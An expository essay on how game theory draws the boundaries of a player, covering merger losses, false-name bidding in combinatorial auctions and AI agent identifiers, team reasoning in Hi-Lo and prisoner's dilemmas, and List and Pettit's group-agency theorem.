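| Output of the two merging firms together | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output of the outsider | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Price | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Profit of the two merging firms together | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Profit of the outsider | 1/16 | 1/9 |

The merging firms' joint profit falls from 1/8 to 1/9, while the outsider's rises from 1/16 to 1/9. Before the merger, each firm ignored the harm it did to the other when it produced more and lowered the price. The merged firm takes that harm into account, so it produces less than the two did together. If the outsider stayed at 1/4, the merged firm would produce 3/8 and earn 9/64, a little more than the 8/64 the two earned before. But the outsider expands when its rival cuts back, and the merged firm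 loses more from that expansion than it gains from cutting production.

The merged firm could avoid the loss by continuing to produce 1/2, if the outsider believed that it would. But with the outsider at 1/4, producing 1/2 is no longer the merged firm's best choice. The company might get around this by keeping its two halves as rival divisions, each with its own profit target, so that they would still be two players in the model.

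*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to this effect. Its best-known result is that a merger must include at least 80 per cent of the firms to be profitable. The figure comes from the same arithmetic. With n firms, each earns 1/(n + 1)², so a merger of m firms is profitable only if 1/(n − m + 2)² is greater than m/(n + 1)². If four out of five firms merge, their combined profit is 1/9 both before and after, so they break even. If eight out of ten merge, they lose, but if nine out of ten merge, they gain.

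The 80 per cent rule depends on strong assumptions. As in the 1980 working paper, *Losses from Merger*, the firms are identical, sell the same product and have constant unit costs, demand is linear, and the merger brings no savings. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* gives a well-behaved demand function under which firms gain from any merger, even without savings. The rule is therefore a poor guide to whether two particular companies should merge, but it does show that a modeller can't assume that replacing two players with one will make them better off. Fishing boats that merge can face a similar problem, while firms that only share pricing software raise a separate legal question.

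### Bidding under false names

In the examples so far, everybody could see who had merged with whom, but on the internet one person can often pose as several. The consequences are clearest in auctions, because their rules define exactly how the result depends on the list of bidders.

In a second-price auction for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them, since their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this to several items that buyers may want in combination. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value. Each winner pays for the loss they cause the other bidders, which is the highest total value the others could have had without that winner, minus the total they get with that winner present. If each bidder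 uses only one name, honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the others do.

Suppose an auctioneer sells two items, and a rival values the pair at 8 but either item alone at nothing. A second bidder values the pair at 7. If both bid honestly, the rival wins and pays 7. But the second bidder can enter under two names, bidding 8 for the first item under one name and 8 for the second item under the other. These bids total 16 and beat the rival's 8. The auctioneer charges each name the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get, as measured by their bids. Without the first name, the others could get at most 8, from either the rival or the second name. With the first name present, they still get 8, because the second name wins its item. The first name therefore pays 8 − 8 = 0, and by the same reasoning so does the second. The second bidder gets both items for free, the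 seller earns nothing, and the rival gets neither item despite valuing the pair more.

Each false name makes the other appear to do no harm. But the bidder risks overpaying. If the rival had bid 12, each name would have paid 4, and the bidder would have spent 8 on a pair worth 7.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) worked out the theory of false-name bidding in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. In their model, each bidder controls a set of identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, that only the bidder knows about. A bidder can pretend to be several people but can't impersonate another real bidder. The auctioneer deals with identifiers, but the payoffs go to the bidders behind them. In one example, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 when bidding under one name, but only 5 + 5 = 10 when splitting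 the bid between two names, without exaggerating any value.

An auction is false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name. No false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always give the items to those who value them most. The proof is by contradiction, so suppose an auction had both properties.

1. Ann values the first item at 7, Carl values the second at 7, and a rival values only the pair, at 8. Ann and Carl should win. Ann would still win if her item were worth just over 1 to her, and in that case the auction could not charge her more than about 1. It can't charge her more when her value is 7 either, or she would claim the lower value. The same goes for Carl.
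2. Now a single bidder values each item at 7 and both at 14, against the same rival. This bidder could pose as Ann and Carl and pay about 2 in total. To remove the temptation, the auction must sell the pair to an honest bidder for no more than about 2.
3. Finally, a bidder values each item at 3 and both at 6. The rival, at 8, should win. But by claiming to value each item at 7, this bidder gets the pair for about 2 and gains about 4 by lying.

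An auctioneer who wants protection against false names must therefore accept that the items will sometimes go to bidders who value them less than others do. One crude method is to sell everything as a single bundle, so that a bidder gains nothing by using a second name. With Ann, Carl and the rival, the bundle goes to the rival, who values it at 8, although dividing the items between Ann and Carl would have given a total value of 14. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) proposed a false-name-proof auction that did better than bundling in simulations, though it can't guarantee the best allocation.

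The VCG auction is false-name-proof without added protection if each additional bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there are. This condition holds, for example, when the items are identical units and each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. It fails in the example with the rival who wants only the pair, because adding the first false name to the rival's bid leaves the best total at 8, and adding the second raises it to 16.

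Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted kind of collusion, but a defence against one is not always a defence against the other. In their example with two items and two bidders, false names bring no benefit but collusion does. Honest bidders each pay 8 for an item worth 10 to them, but both pay nothing if each hides its interest in the item the other wants. Conversely, suppose a seller sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from those willing to pay it. No group can gain by misreporting its values, but a bidder with one competitor can raise its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3 by entering twice, and to 99/100 by entering under 99 names.

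### What identifiers can prove

Yokoo and colleagues already thought in 2002 that another identifier, such as an e-mail address, was easy to get. Making 99 names look like 99 customers still took some effort, because someone had to write the messages, keep each customer's story separate and place the bids. AI agents can do this work, and a person can run many copies of one at once. An active name that answers sensibly is therefore much weaker evidence of a separate person behind it.

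One response is to give AI agents identifiers that services can check. This work was still under way in late 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that it was a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It came up in the working group on OAuth, a standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf with limited permissions, and in a group on the identity of software running across several systems. There was also an exploratory session on tracing how agents delegate and interact. Flanagan expects that deciding when to use the new mechanisms, and what information to send through them, will be at least as hard as developing them.

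Part of the difficulty is deciding what to identify. In a joint session, the two groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying an instance, which is one running copy of it. An agent may also create a subagent to do part of a task, and it isn't obvious what a service needs to know about that subagent. Neither kind of identifier would tell an auctioneer looking for false names whether two bids come from the same bidder. Two rival bidders using the same company's agent would share a software identifier, and one bidder running 99 copies would have 99 instance identifiers.

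Flanagan also distinguishes authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the request is allowed. A service can confirm that an agent has permission to spend 500 dollars without learning who gave the permission, which is an advantage for most purchases. In the two-item auction, checking permission alone would not help, because both false names could have genuine permission from the same person.

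The auctioneer would need to know whether the agents have the same principal. A record of who delegated what to whom could show this, and would also help settle who is liable when an agent overspends. Flanagan worries that such records would let services connect a person's activities across contexts. An agent's instructions may reveal that its user has a medical condition, or wants to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could identify the person behind it, even if nobody intended this.

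A personhood credential is a proposed way round this. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and the person can later prove to a service that they hold one without saying who they are. If the service can also recognise a credential it has seen before, it can limit each person to one account. The bidder in the auction would then need an accomplice instead of an invented second name.

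That makes cheating more expensive, but it doesn't rule it out. People can lend or sell their credentials, and a bidder may be able to pay a relative a small fee to place a bid. A credential also doesn't prove that the agent using it is doing what its holder wants. Companies bid in many auctions too, but they aren't persons in this sense, and one owner can set up several. Even with a perfect system of one credential per person, the auctioneer would be counting people rather than the independent interests it needs to count.

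## Players who ask what "we" should do

An auctioneer or a modeller draws the boundary of a player from outside, but players can also draw it themselves through the question they ask before choosing. Someone who asks "what should I do?" treats herself as a separate decision-maker, while someone who asks "what should we do?" and then does her part of the answer is using team reasoning. The unit of agency is whatever asks the question and acts on the answer, so in team reasoning it is the group.

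### The Hi-Lo game

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately, partly in response to a game that looks too easy to need one. Two players each choose High or Low without talking, with the same payoffs as in Osborne's game with B and C.

| | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 1 thinks that player 2 will choose High with probability p, High is worth 2p to her and Low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose High if p is above 1/3. But she can't work out p from the game. Knowing that player 2 is rational doesn't help, because he will choose High only if he thinks it likely enough that she will, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. The same chain of expectations supports Low. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that perfectly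 rational players who look only for best replies have no valid argument for High, even though both prefer the outcome it leads to. In experiments, though, the overwhelming majority of people choose High, even when the options have neutral labels.

A player could also choose High by assuming that the other picks at random, since High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low 1/2. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by imperfect rationality, but some people may still play this way.

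Team reasoning reaches High in a different way. In Gold and Sugden's version, a player reasons from four premises. She belongs to the group. It is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, seeing it as a single unit with a single goal. It is also common knowledge what that goal is and which single combination of actions serves it best. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. She concludes that she should do her part of the best combination, which in Hi-Lo is choosing High. She never has to forecast the other player's choice, so the endless chain of forecasts doesn't start. The players also don't have to be alike, as copies of an AI model are when someone tells them they face themselves.

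Each member of a team works out the best combination of actions, as a director would, and then does their own part. Bacharach called this "do-it-yourself direction" (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019, *Team agency and conditional games*). One of his examples is the offside trap in football, where the defenders all run forward at the same moment to leave the attackers offside.

In Hi-Lo, players who ask what "we" should do get the same result as if a modeller had assigned both decisions to one player. But the two people still choose separately, with no added information and no shared coin to flip. Their team may last for only one decision, so it need not be a group agent, meaning a collective with its own representations and goals and the capacity to act on them.

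The argument also works only if there is a single best combination. If two players win 1 each by both naming heads or both naming tails, two combinations tie for best, and the premises don't determine which one to choose. People in experiments still tend to choose heads, which suggests that they use something outside the payoffs, such as which word usually comes first.

### What makes someone identify with a group

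None of this explains why a player would think of the group as "us". The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that people should choose their unit of agency by asking which of the units possible in their circumstances would be best, and then help to form it. Gold, in *Team Reasoning*, objects that this comparison needs a source of goals. If the goals are the individual's own, it isn't clear why they should count for more than the group's. Hurley could appeal to moral goals that belong to nobody in particular, but in practice an individual would have to decide what they are.

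According to Bacharach, whether a player identifies with a group depends on how she frames the situation and isn't a choice, much as people see a well-known ambiguous drawing as either a duck or a rabbit. Some features of a game encourage the "we" frame, especially an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. Both Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma have this feature. But in the prisoner's dilemma a player may also notice that the other could double-cross her, which discourages the "we" frame. A player reasons as a team member if she has the "we" frame in mind, and as an individual otherwise.

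Sugden leaves more to the player's decision. A person may see a problem as one for the group and still decide not to endorse team reasoning. Even if she endorses it, she acts on it only if she has reason to believe that the others also identify with the group and endorse team reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Her belief about the others might come from public promises or from experience, as when people give directions to strangers because most others do the same.

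Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, fits both accounts into three steps: noticing a consideration, treating it as relevant to the choice, and acting on it. A shopper may not notice where an orange comes from, may notice but not care, or may care and buy it anyway. A player can notice that a group could act together without identifying with it. Bacharach thinks psychological processes move people from one step to the next, while Sugden thinks people decide whether to take each step. Neither believes a person can choose the unit of agency simply as a means to her goals, because every goal already belongs to some agent. Gold agrees that if identifying with a group is rational, it must be in some richer sense.

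Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about whether members may end up worse off for the team's sake. Bacharach expected a team to prefer any outcome that is better for some members and worse for none. He also expected it to respect fairness, but treated this as a hypothesis to test. He allowed that members might sacrifice themselves for the team, as some people do for nationalist movements. Sugden sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage, so he thinks it should not leave any member worse off.

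### When some members may not follow

Bacharach also asked what a team should do when it can't rely on everyone. In his model, each member follows the team with probability w and otherwise does something predictable. Circumspect team reasoning means choosing the instructions that give the team the best average result, given that some members will ignore them. Only the members who follow the team need to know w. Bacharach thought that someone who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets a sense of how likely others are to do so. This is a strong assumption, since people can easily misjudge how many others think as they do.

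Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −3. The team's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, which is 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0.5 if they differ. Anyone who doesn't follow the team will defect.

If the team tells both members to cooperate, they both do so with probability w², exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither does with probability (1 − w)². The average payoff is

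3w² + 0.5 × 2w(1 − w) + (1 − w)² = 1 − w + 3w².

Telling both to defect gives 1 for certain. Telling both to cooperate is therefore better only if 3w² is greater than w, which means w must be above 1/3. Telling just one member to cooperate gives 1 − w/2, which is worse than 1 unless w is zero.

| Probability of following (w) | Team's average payoff | Average for a member who follows | Average for a member who defects |
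|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | −1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

When w is between 1/3 and 2/3, the team as a whole gains from the instruction to cooperate, but the members who follow it do worse on average than if everybody had defected. Bacharach's team members accept this because they want what is best for the group. Sugden's team members would refuse, and not only in this range, because they don't act as a team without assurance that the other will cooperate.

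The threshold depends on how bad it is for the team when only one member cooperates. If the team's payoff is C when both members cooperate, D when both defect and F when only one cooperates, Gold's formula for the threshold amounts to 2(D − F)/(C + D − 2F). If F is at least as large as D, there is no threshold. For example, if the lone cooperator lost only 1 instead of 3, F would be 1.5, and the team should tell its members to cooperate however unlikely they are to follow, so a member would cooperate even if she were almost certain that the other would take advantage of her.

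### Altruism, agreements and changed payoffs

Team reasoning differs from altruism. An altruist wants good things for other people but still asks what she should do, given what they will probably do. Suppose both players in this prisoner's dilemma become altruists and each wants the highest average payoff. Each now values the outcome at 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0.5 if only one cooperates. Cooperating is the best reply to cooperating, but defecting is still the best reply to defecting. The game is now much like Hi-Lo, and each altruist still has to guess what the other will do.

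A binding agreement changes the consequences of a choice. Under a contract with an enforceable penalty of 5 for defecting, a lone defector gets −1 instead of 4, and if both players defect, each gets −4 instead of 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does, so individual reasoning is enough. Team reasoning requires no contract or communication between the players. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory lies between these two. She holds that people form a group by publicly committing themselves to it, and that this commitment obliges them to act as members even if nobody enforces it.

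Many game theorists think that changes to the payoffs are enough to explain how players who ask what "we" should do behave. The economist Ken Binmore made the best-known argument for this in 1994, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. A player's payoffs represent everything that matters to the player's choice, including any concern for other people or for a team.
2. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of this kind, defecting is better whatever the other player does.
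3. If a rational player cooperates, the payoffs must therefore have been different, and the modeller has written down the wrong game.
4. With the right payoffs, ordinary individual reasoning explains the cooperation.
5. There is therefore no need for a second unit of agency.

Ross gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the same payoffs as Osborne's dilemma. If concern for the team raises the value of mutual cooperation from 2 to 4 for each player, cooperating becomes the best reply to cooperating. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating is consistent with standard theory. If weaker concern raises the value only to 2.5, defecting still gives each player the higher payoff.

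Gold and Sugden can accept the first three premises for players who think as individuals. They dispute the fourth, and their main evidence is Hi-Lo. The players in that game already get identical payoffs in every outcome, so neither concern for the team nor aversion to inequality makes a difference. A wish to return kindness doesn't rule out Low, because when both choose Low, each is doing the best they can for the other, given the other's choice. In Ross's modified dilemma, both defecting remains an equilibrium, so the new payoffs permit cooperation without singling it out.

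Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, shows that this reply goes too far if it means that no change of payoffs could work. The familiar kinds of change fail, and he proves this for several broad classes of them. To rule out Low, a player would have to prefer High, which pays 0, to Low, which pays 1, when the other player chooses Low. That preference is odd, but a player might have it if she cared about which group actions she takes part in. Duijf proves that a theory in which players care about this can match every recommendation of team reasoning in games with a unique best group action.

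One example of such a preference is a bonus of 2 for doing one's part in the best joint plan. High would then be worth 4 or 2, depending on the other player's choice, and Low would be worth 0 or 1, so High would be better either way. This lets us keep the fourth premise as a claim about behaviour. But a player can't know which action earns the bonus without working out what is best for the group, so they still have to answer "what should we do?" to know their own payoffs. Choices in a single game may not show whether somebody reasoned as a team member or as an individual with unusual preferences.

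### What experiments can separate

When people play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent of them cooperate, according to figures Gold and Sugden take from a 1995 survey. Bacharach thought his theory explained this split, with some people seeing the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me".

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, puts the rate of first-time cooperation slightly higher, at somewhat more than half, but attributes it to habit. In everyday life people meet again and can punish those who cheat, so cooperating can be an equilibrium. They bring the habit into the laboratory and lose it with practice. When subjects play repeatedly, with a new opponent each time, play comes close to the game's equilibrium after about ten rounds. Two surveys of public-goods experiments found that 90 per cent of subjects ended up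 contributing nothing.

Binmore also draws on an experiment by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger in which the Orma, an East African people, played a public goods game. They contributed generously, even though there was no punishment for giving nothing. Ensminger's research assistants had immediately recognised it as the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to these collections, so the players may have been following a familiar rule.

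The decline with practice counts against the idea that most people have a fixed and strong concern for others. It is less of a problem for Bacharach's view that people switch between frames. Team reasoners who meet defectors may start to think as individuals. Even if they don't, they may lower their estimate of w, and once it falls below the threshold, circumspect team reasoners will defect too.

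Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose tried to separate the theories experimentally. As Gold describes it, they built games with a single equilibrium that was not the best outcome for the team, so that individual and team reasoning recommended different choices. Duijf lists their results among those that team reasoning can explain. However, the team's best outcomes also gave the highest total payoff, so a player who individually wanted the highest total could have made the same choices as a team reasoner if she expected the others to do so too.

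Another approach is to look at identification itself. In *Testing team reasoning*, Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) ran two studies of games in which players want to match each other's choices but can't communicate. They report that group identification is related to coordination, as the theory predicts. But people who feel close to their partners may also be better at guessing what they will choose, so this link doesn't show that they asked what "we" should do.

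### Teams that don't reason

Ross accepts Binmore's point about payoffs but thinks Bacharach was right to notice that people often seem to choose as if the welfare of a group were their own. Ross finds soldiers who take extraordinary risks for their comrades a more convincing example than footballers, because a selfish footballer who wants to be popular with the fans might play the same way as one devoted to the team.

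He objects to the word "reasoning". Hofmeyr and Ross count behaviour as chosen if incentives could change it. They point to experiments in which an adult pretends to struggle with a task and children as young as 14 months join in without being offered a reward. It seems unlikely that the children first work out the best combination of actions.

For a more general account, Hofmeyr and Ross turn to Wynn Stirling's theory of conditional games, developed for AI systems whose parts each have their own utility function. In a conditional game, one player's preferences can depend on another's. Suppose the chair of a company wants to attempt a risky takeover. If she e-mails the directors a week before the meeting, they may arrive with firm opinions of their own. If she announces the plan at the meeting, they can watch each other's reactions before deciding, and the vote may turn out differently. Stirling's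 method combines these influences into a group preference, works out what each member now wants, and then looks for equilibria in the usual way.

This explains how a team can shape its members' preferences without anyone asking what "we" should do. But if the directors' settled preferences amount to a Hi-Lo game, both choosing Low is still an equilibrium, so the original puzzle of why they choose High needs another explanation.

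## When a collective is an agent in its own right

The team in a Hi-Lo game may exist for a single choice, but a court, a company or a political party lasts longer, and people expect it to take positions on many questions and act on them. Some philosophers think such a body is best understood as an agent, which would make it a possible player.

### Three conditions for agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known version of this view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. List restated its conditions for agency in an interview that Franklin and Rachman published as *Q&A* (2026). An agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with the environment in pursuit of them.

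Even a simple robot can meet this standard. Pettit describes one that scans a table top and, when it finds a bottle on its side, moves over and stands it up. The robot has a representation of which bottles are lying down, the goal of having them upright and the means to pursue that goal.

According to List, a crowd moving through a public space is not an agent in its own right. It may form lanes and jams that nobody planned, but it has no goal of its own. A company usually is an agent, because it keeps accounts and sales forecasts, its board sets targets, and its staff sign contracts and ship goods to meet those targets. List gives the Roman Catholic Church as an example of a very old group agent.

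A swarm is a large number of AI agents working at once, and whether it qualifies depends on how it is organised. Suppose a firm sets a hundred AI agents to look for bugs in a program. If they share a goal, a record of what they have checked and a way of dividing the remaining work, the swarm arguably meets all three conditions. A hundred shopping agents that each book flights for a different customer do not meet them, even if together they push up fares. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, makes a similar distinction between one population of agents with a single owner and agents of many owners who negotiate with each other.

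A swarm that qualifies as an agent may still be just another way to use more computing power on a task, which is how the philosopher Toby Ord sees swarms (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). In Ord's comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in total as one agent to do equally well. Each of the four used only half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens. If a swarm does nothing more than this, other players can treat it as one fast agent.

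Franklin asked List whether recent AI systems show early signs of group agency or are still collections of individual agents. List began with aggregation, the pooling of many people's judgments. He described a study from the 1990s in which Nicholas Miller used a class's multiple-choice exams to create a hypothetical student who gave the most common answer to each question. This student did much better than the average real one. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and the figure rises as more people join.

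Miller's hypothetical student had no goals and never acted, so good collective answers are not enough for group agency. List addresses a different question, how to treat AI systems. He regards companies and other group agents as the first artificial agents, and thinks the long debate about how to treat them offers a template for AI. He drew the same parallel five years earlier in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, mainly to ask moral and legal questions, such as who is responsible for harm that cannot be traced to any individual.

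### Majorities that contradict themselves

Pooling answers becomes harder when the questions are connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholarship in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q).

| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
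|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but one majority accepts p, another accepts q and a third rejects "p and q". The defendant is found liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the verdict. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise whenever people discuss connected questions and need a common view.

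A group's majority votes can also become inconsistent over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority might well vote no, and the party then couldn't keep all three commitments without borrowing.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any group of two or more people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and its negation. A rule takes the members' judgments and produces the group's. They place three conditions on the rule:

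- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

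No rule that meets all three can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logic. Complete means that, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. Closed under logic means that the group also accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

The proof for three people uses the judges' case. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people support it. Since p, q and "not both p and q" each have two supporters, the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", and therefore p, which it did not accept. The same argument works for any odd number of people. With an even number, the group can split equally over "p and q", and the rule must then accept both the proposition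 and its negation or neither.

A real group therefore has to give something up.

| What the group gives up | What it can do instead | Result for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use majority voting only when members' views line up | No result, because these views do not line up |
| Anonymity | Let one member decide | That member's verdict |
| Systematicity | Vote on the premises and derive the rest | Liable, against the opinion of two judges |
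| Completeness | Require a very large majority | No decision on any of the three questions |

Views line up if the members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so it is as consistent as that person is. Consistency is also guaranteed if accepting a proposition requires the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members, where k is the number of propositions. The three judges vote on three propositions, so more than two-thirds of them, meaning all three, would have to agree.

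Giving up systematicity lets a group reach decisions without a dictator, but it can commit the group to a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. The employees agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so a company that votes on each condition separately will buy the guard.

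### From the theorem to a separate player

List and Pettit use this result to argue that some groups are agents in their own right. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021), which criticises their argument, sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Something is an agent if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to attribute beliefs and goals to it and assume that it acts on them rationally. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance".)
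2. This works for a group only if its views are consistent and cover the questions on which it has to act.
3. By the theorem, a group can't guarantee such views without giving up one of the conditions, and systematicity is the best one to give up.
4. A group that gives up systematicity can hold views that most or even all of its members reject. Two groups whose members think exactly alike can also hold different views because they use different procedures.
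5. Nobody can therefore work out a group's view on a question just from its members' views on that question.
6. To explain and predict what the group does, we have to treat the group itself as an agent.

A modeller who accepts this has a reason to list the employee-owned company as a player when it deals with outsiders. A salesman who asked the three employees whether they wanted the guard would wrongly expect the company not to buy it.

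The last step is the weakest. If the salesman asked about the three premises and knew how the company votes, he could predict the sale without attributing any beliefs to the company. The theorem rules out deriving the group's view from the members' opinions question by question, but the members' full sets of opinions and the procedure still determine that view. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List accepts that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, and argues only that good social science often has to attribute beliefs and goals to groups. So the company is not an additional force alongside its employees, and a game can treat the purchase as the company's decision or as the result of three votes, but not as both.

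*Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) objects that the theorem's conditions don't naturally describe real groups. This makes the theorem less useful for explaining why real groups decide as they do, since many may never have tried to treat every question alike. But it doesn't by itself refute the argument, which requires only that a group can't meet all the conditions.

### Members who vote strategically

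Moen's main objection is that the argument assumes members vote sincerely. Suppose the court votes on the premises. Judge 1 believes there was a valid contract but no breach, so she thinks the defendant is not liable. If everyone votes sincerely, the court will find the defendant liable. If she instead votes no on both premises, the contract premise fails by two votes to one and the court finds the defendant not liable. She doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because voting no on either premise never makes a finding of liability more likely.

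The court has now officially found that there was no valid contract, although two of its three judges believe there was. This is puzzling if we treat the court as an agent with beliefs, but easy to explain if we look at the judges. The verdict also matches what most judges wanted, so the court no longer differs from the majority of its members on the outcome. Moen concludes that the real players are the members. He adds that no voting procedure can guarantee sincerity, and that List and Pettit seem to admit that their two suggestions for encouraging it can't be relied on.

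Defenders of group agency can reply that whether members have a reason to misreport depends on what they care about. Judge 1 has a reason to misreport if only the verdict matters to her. She has less reason if she also wants the court to be right about the contract, perhaps because its finding will affect later cases. Members with no stake in the outcome have no reason to misreport. Group agents also don't need mysterious powers. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), List and Pettit combine the claim that groups literally have attitudes of their own with the rule that good explanations should not appeal to forces above individuals.

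Which model is better depends on the group. If members vote strategically to get the verdict they want, a game with the members as players will predict more. If they vote sincerely and the group stays consistent with its past verdicts, a model with the group as one player can be simpler and just as accurate.

### Agents made of agents

Treating only a company or only its employees as players leaves out cases where both levels matter. Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that there is not yet a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, and that AI safety needs one. He would like the theory to treat wholes and parts as the same type of object, so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" is not good enough. The objects should represent goals and beliefs, and the theory should be able to describe real conflicts between levels, including a whole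 that gains agency at its parts' expense. His examples include a company that wants its employees to become more loyal.

Kulveit wrote the post as a conversation with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude raised the complaint that players, coalitions and games are usually different types of object in game theory. Game theorists can combine several players into one composite player of the same type, as they do with bridge partners. But the partners then disappear from the list of players, so the model can't show the pair wanting one thing and North another. Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before von Neumann, when people knew a lot about conflict and cooperation from war and board games but had no common mathematics for it.

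A reviewer of the post suggested a simple test for when several agents share an intention. A set of agents has "collective intent" if some belief and some goal would make their joint choice the single best one. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. One agent can have a good reason to toss, for example if it thinks the other would exploit a predictable choice. But if both toss, they don't have collective intent, because whatever goal the pair has, choosing whichever of the four possible results best serves it would be at least as good as leaving the result to chance.

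### Groups in which every member gains

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes a model that meets Kulveit's first requirement. It represents every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent gives high probability to outcomes it likes, and acts by drawing an outcome from its distribution. Its payoff from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this payoff because training pushes language models to give the right text a high log-probability.

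Agents form a group by logarithmic pooling. Each member has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each outcome, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities before rescaling. The group counts as composed only if no member's average payoff is lower when the group chooses than when that member chooses alone.

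Suppose two friends are ordering a dish to share. Both usually want pizza, but one sometimes prefers curry and the other sushi.

| Who chooses | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | First friend's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Second friend | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.533 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

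For pizza, the square root of 0.90 × 0.90 is 0.90. For curry and sushi, the square root of 0.09 × 0.01 is 0.03 each. The three values add up to 0.96, and dividing each by 0.96 gives the third row. The first friend gains about 0.040, and so, by symmetry, does the second, because they order pizza more often and dishes that only one of them likes less often.

Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which is like tossing a coin to decide who orders. Each friend loses about 0.088 because the other chooses half the time. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

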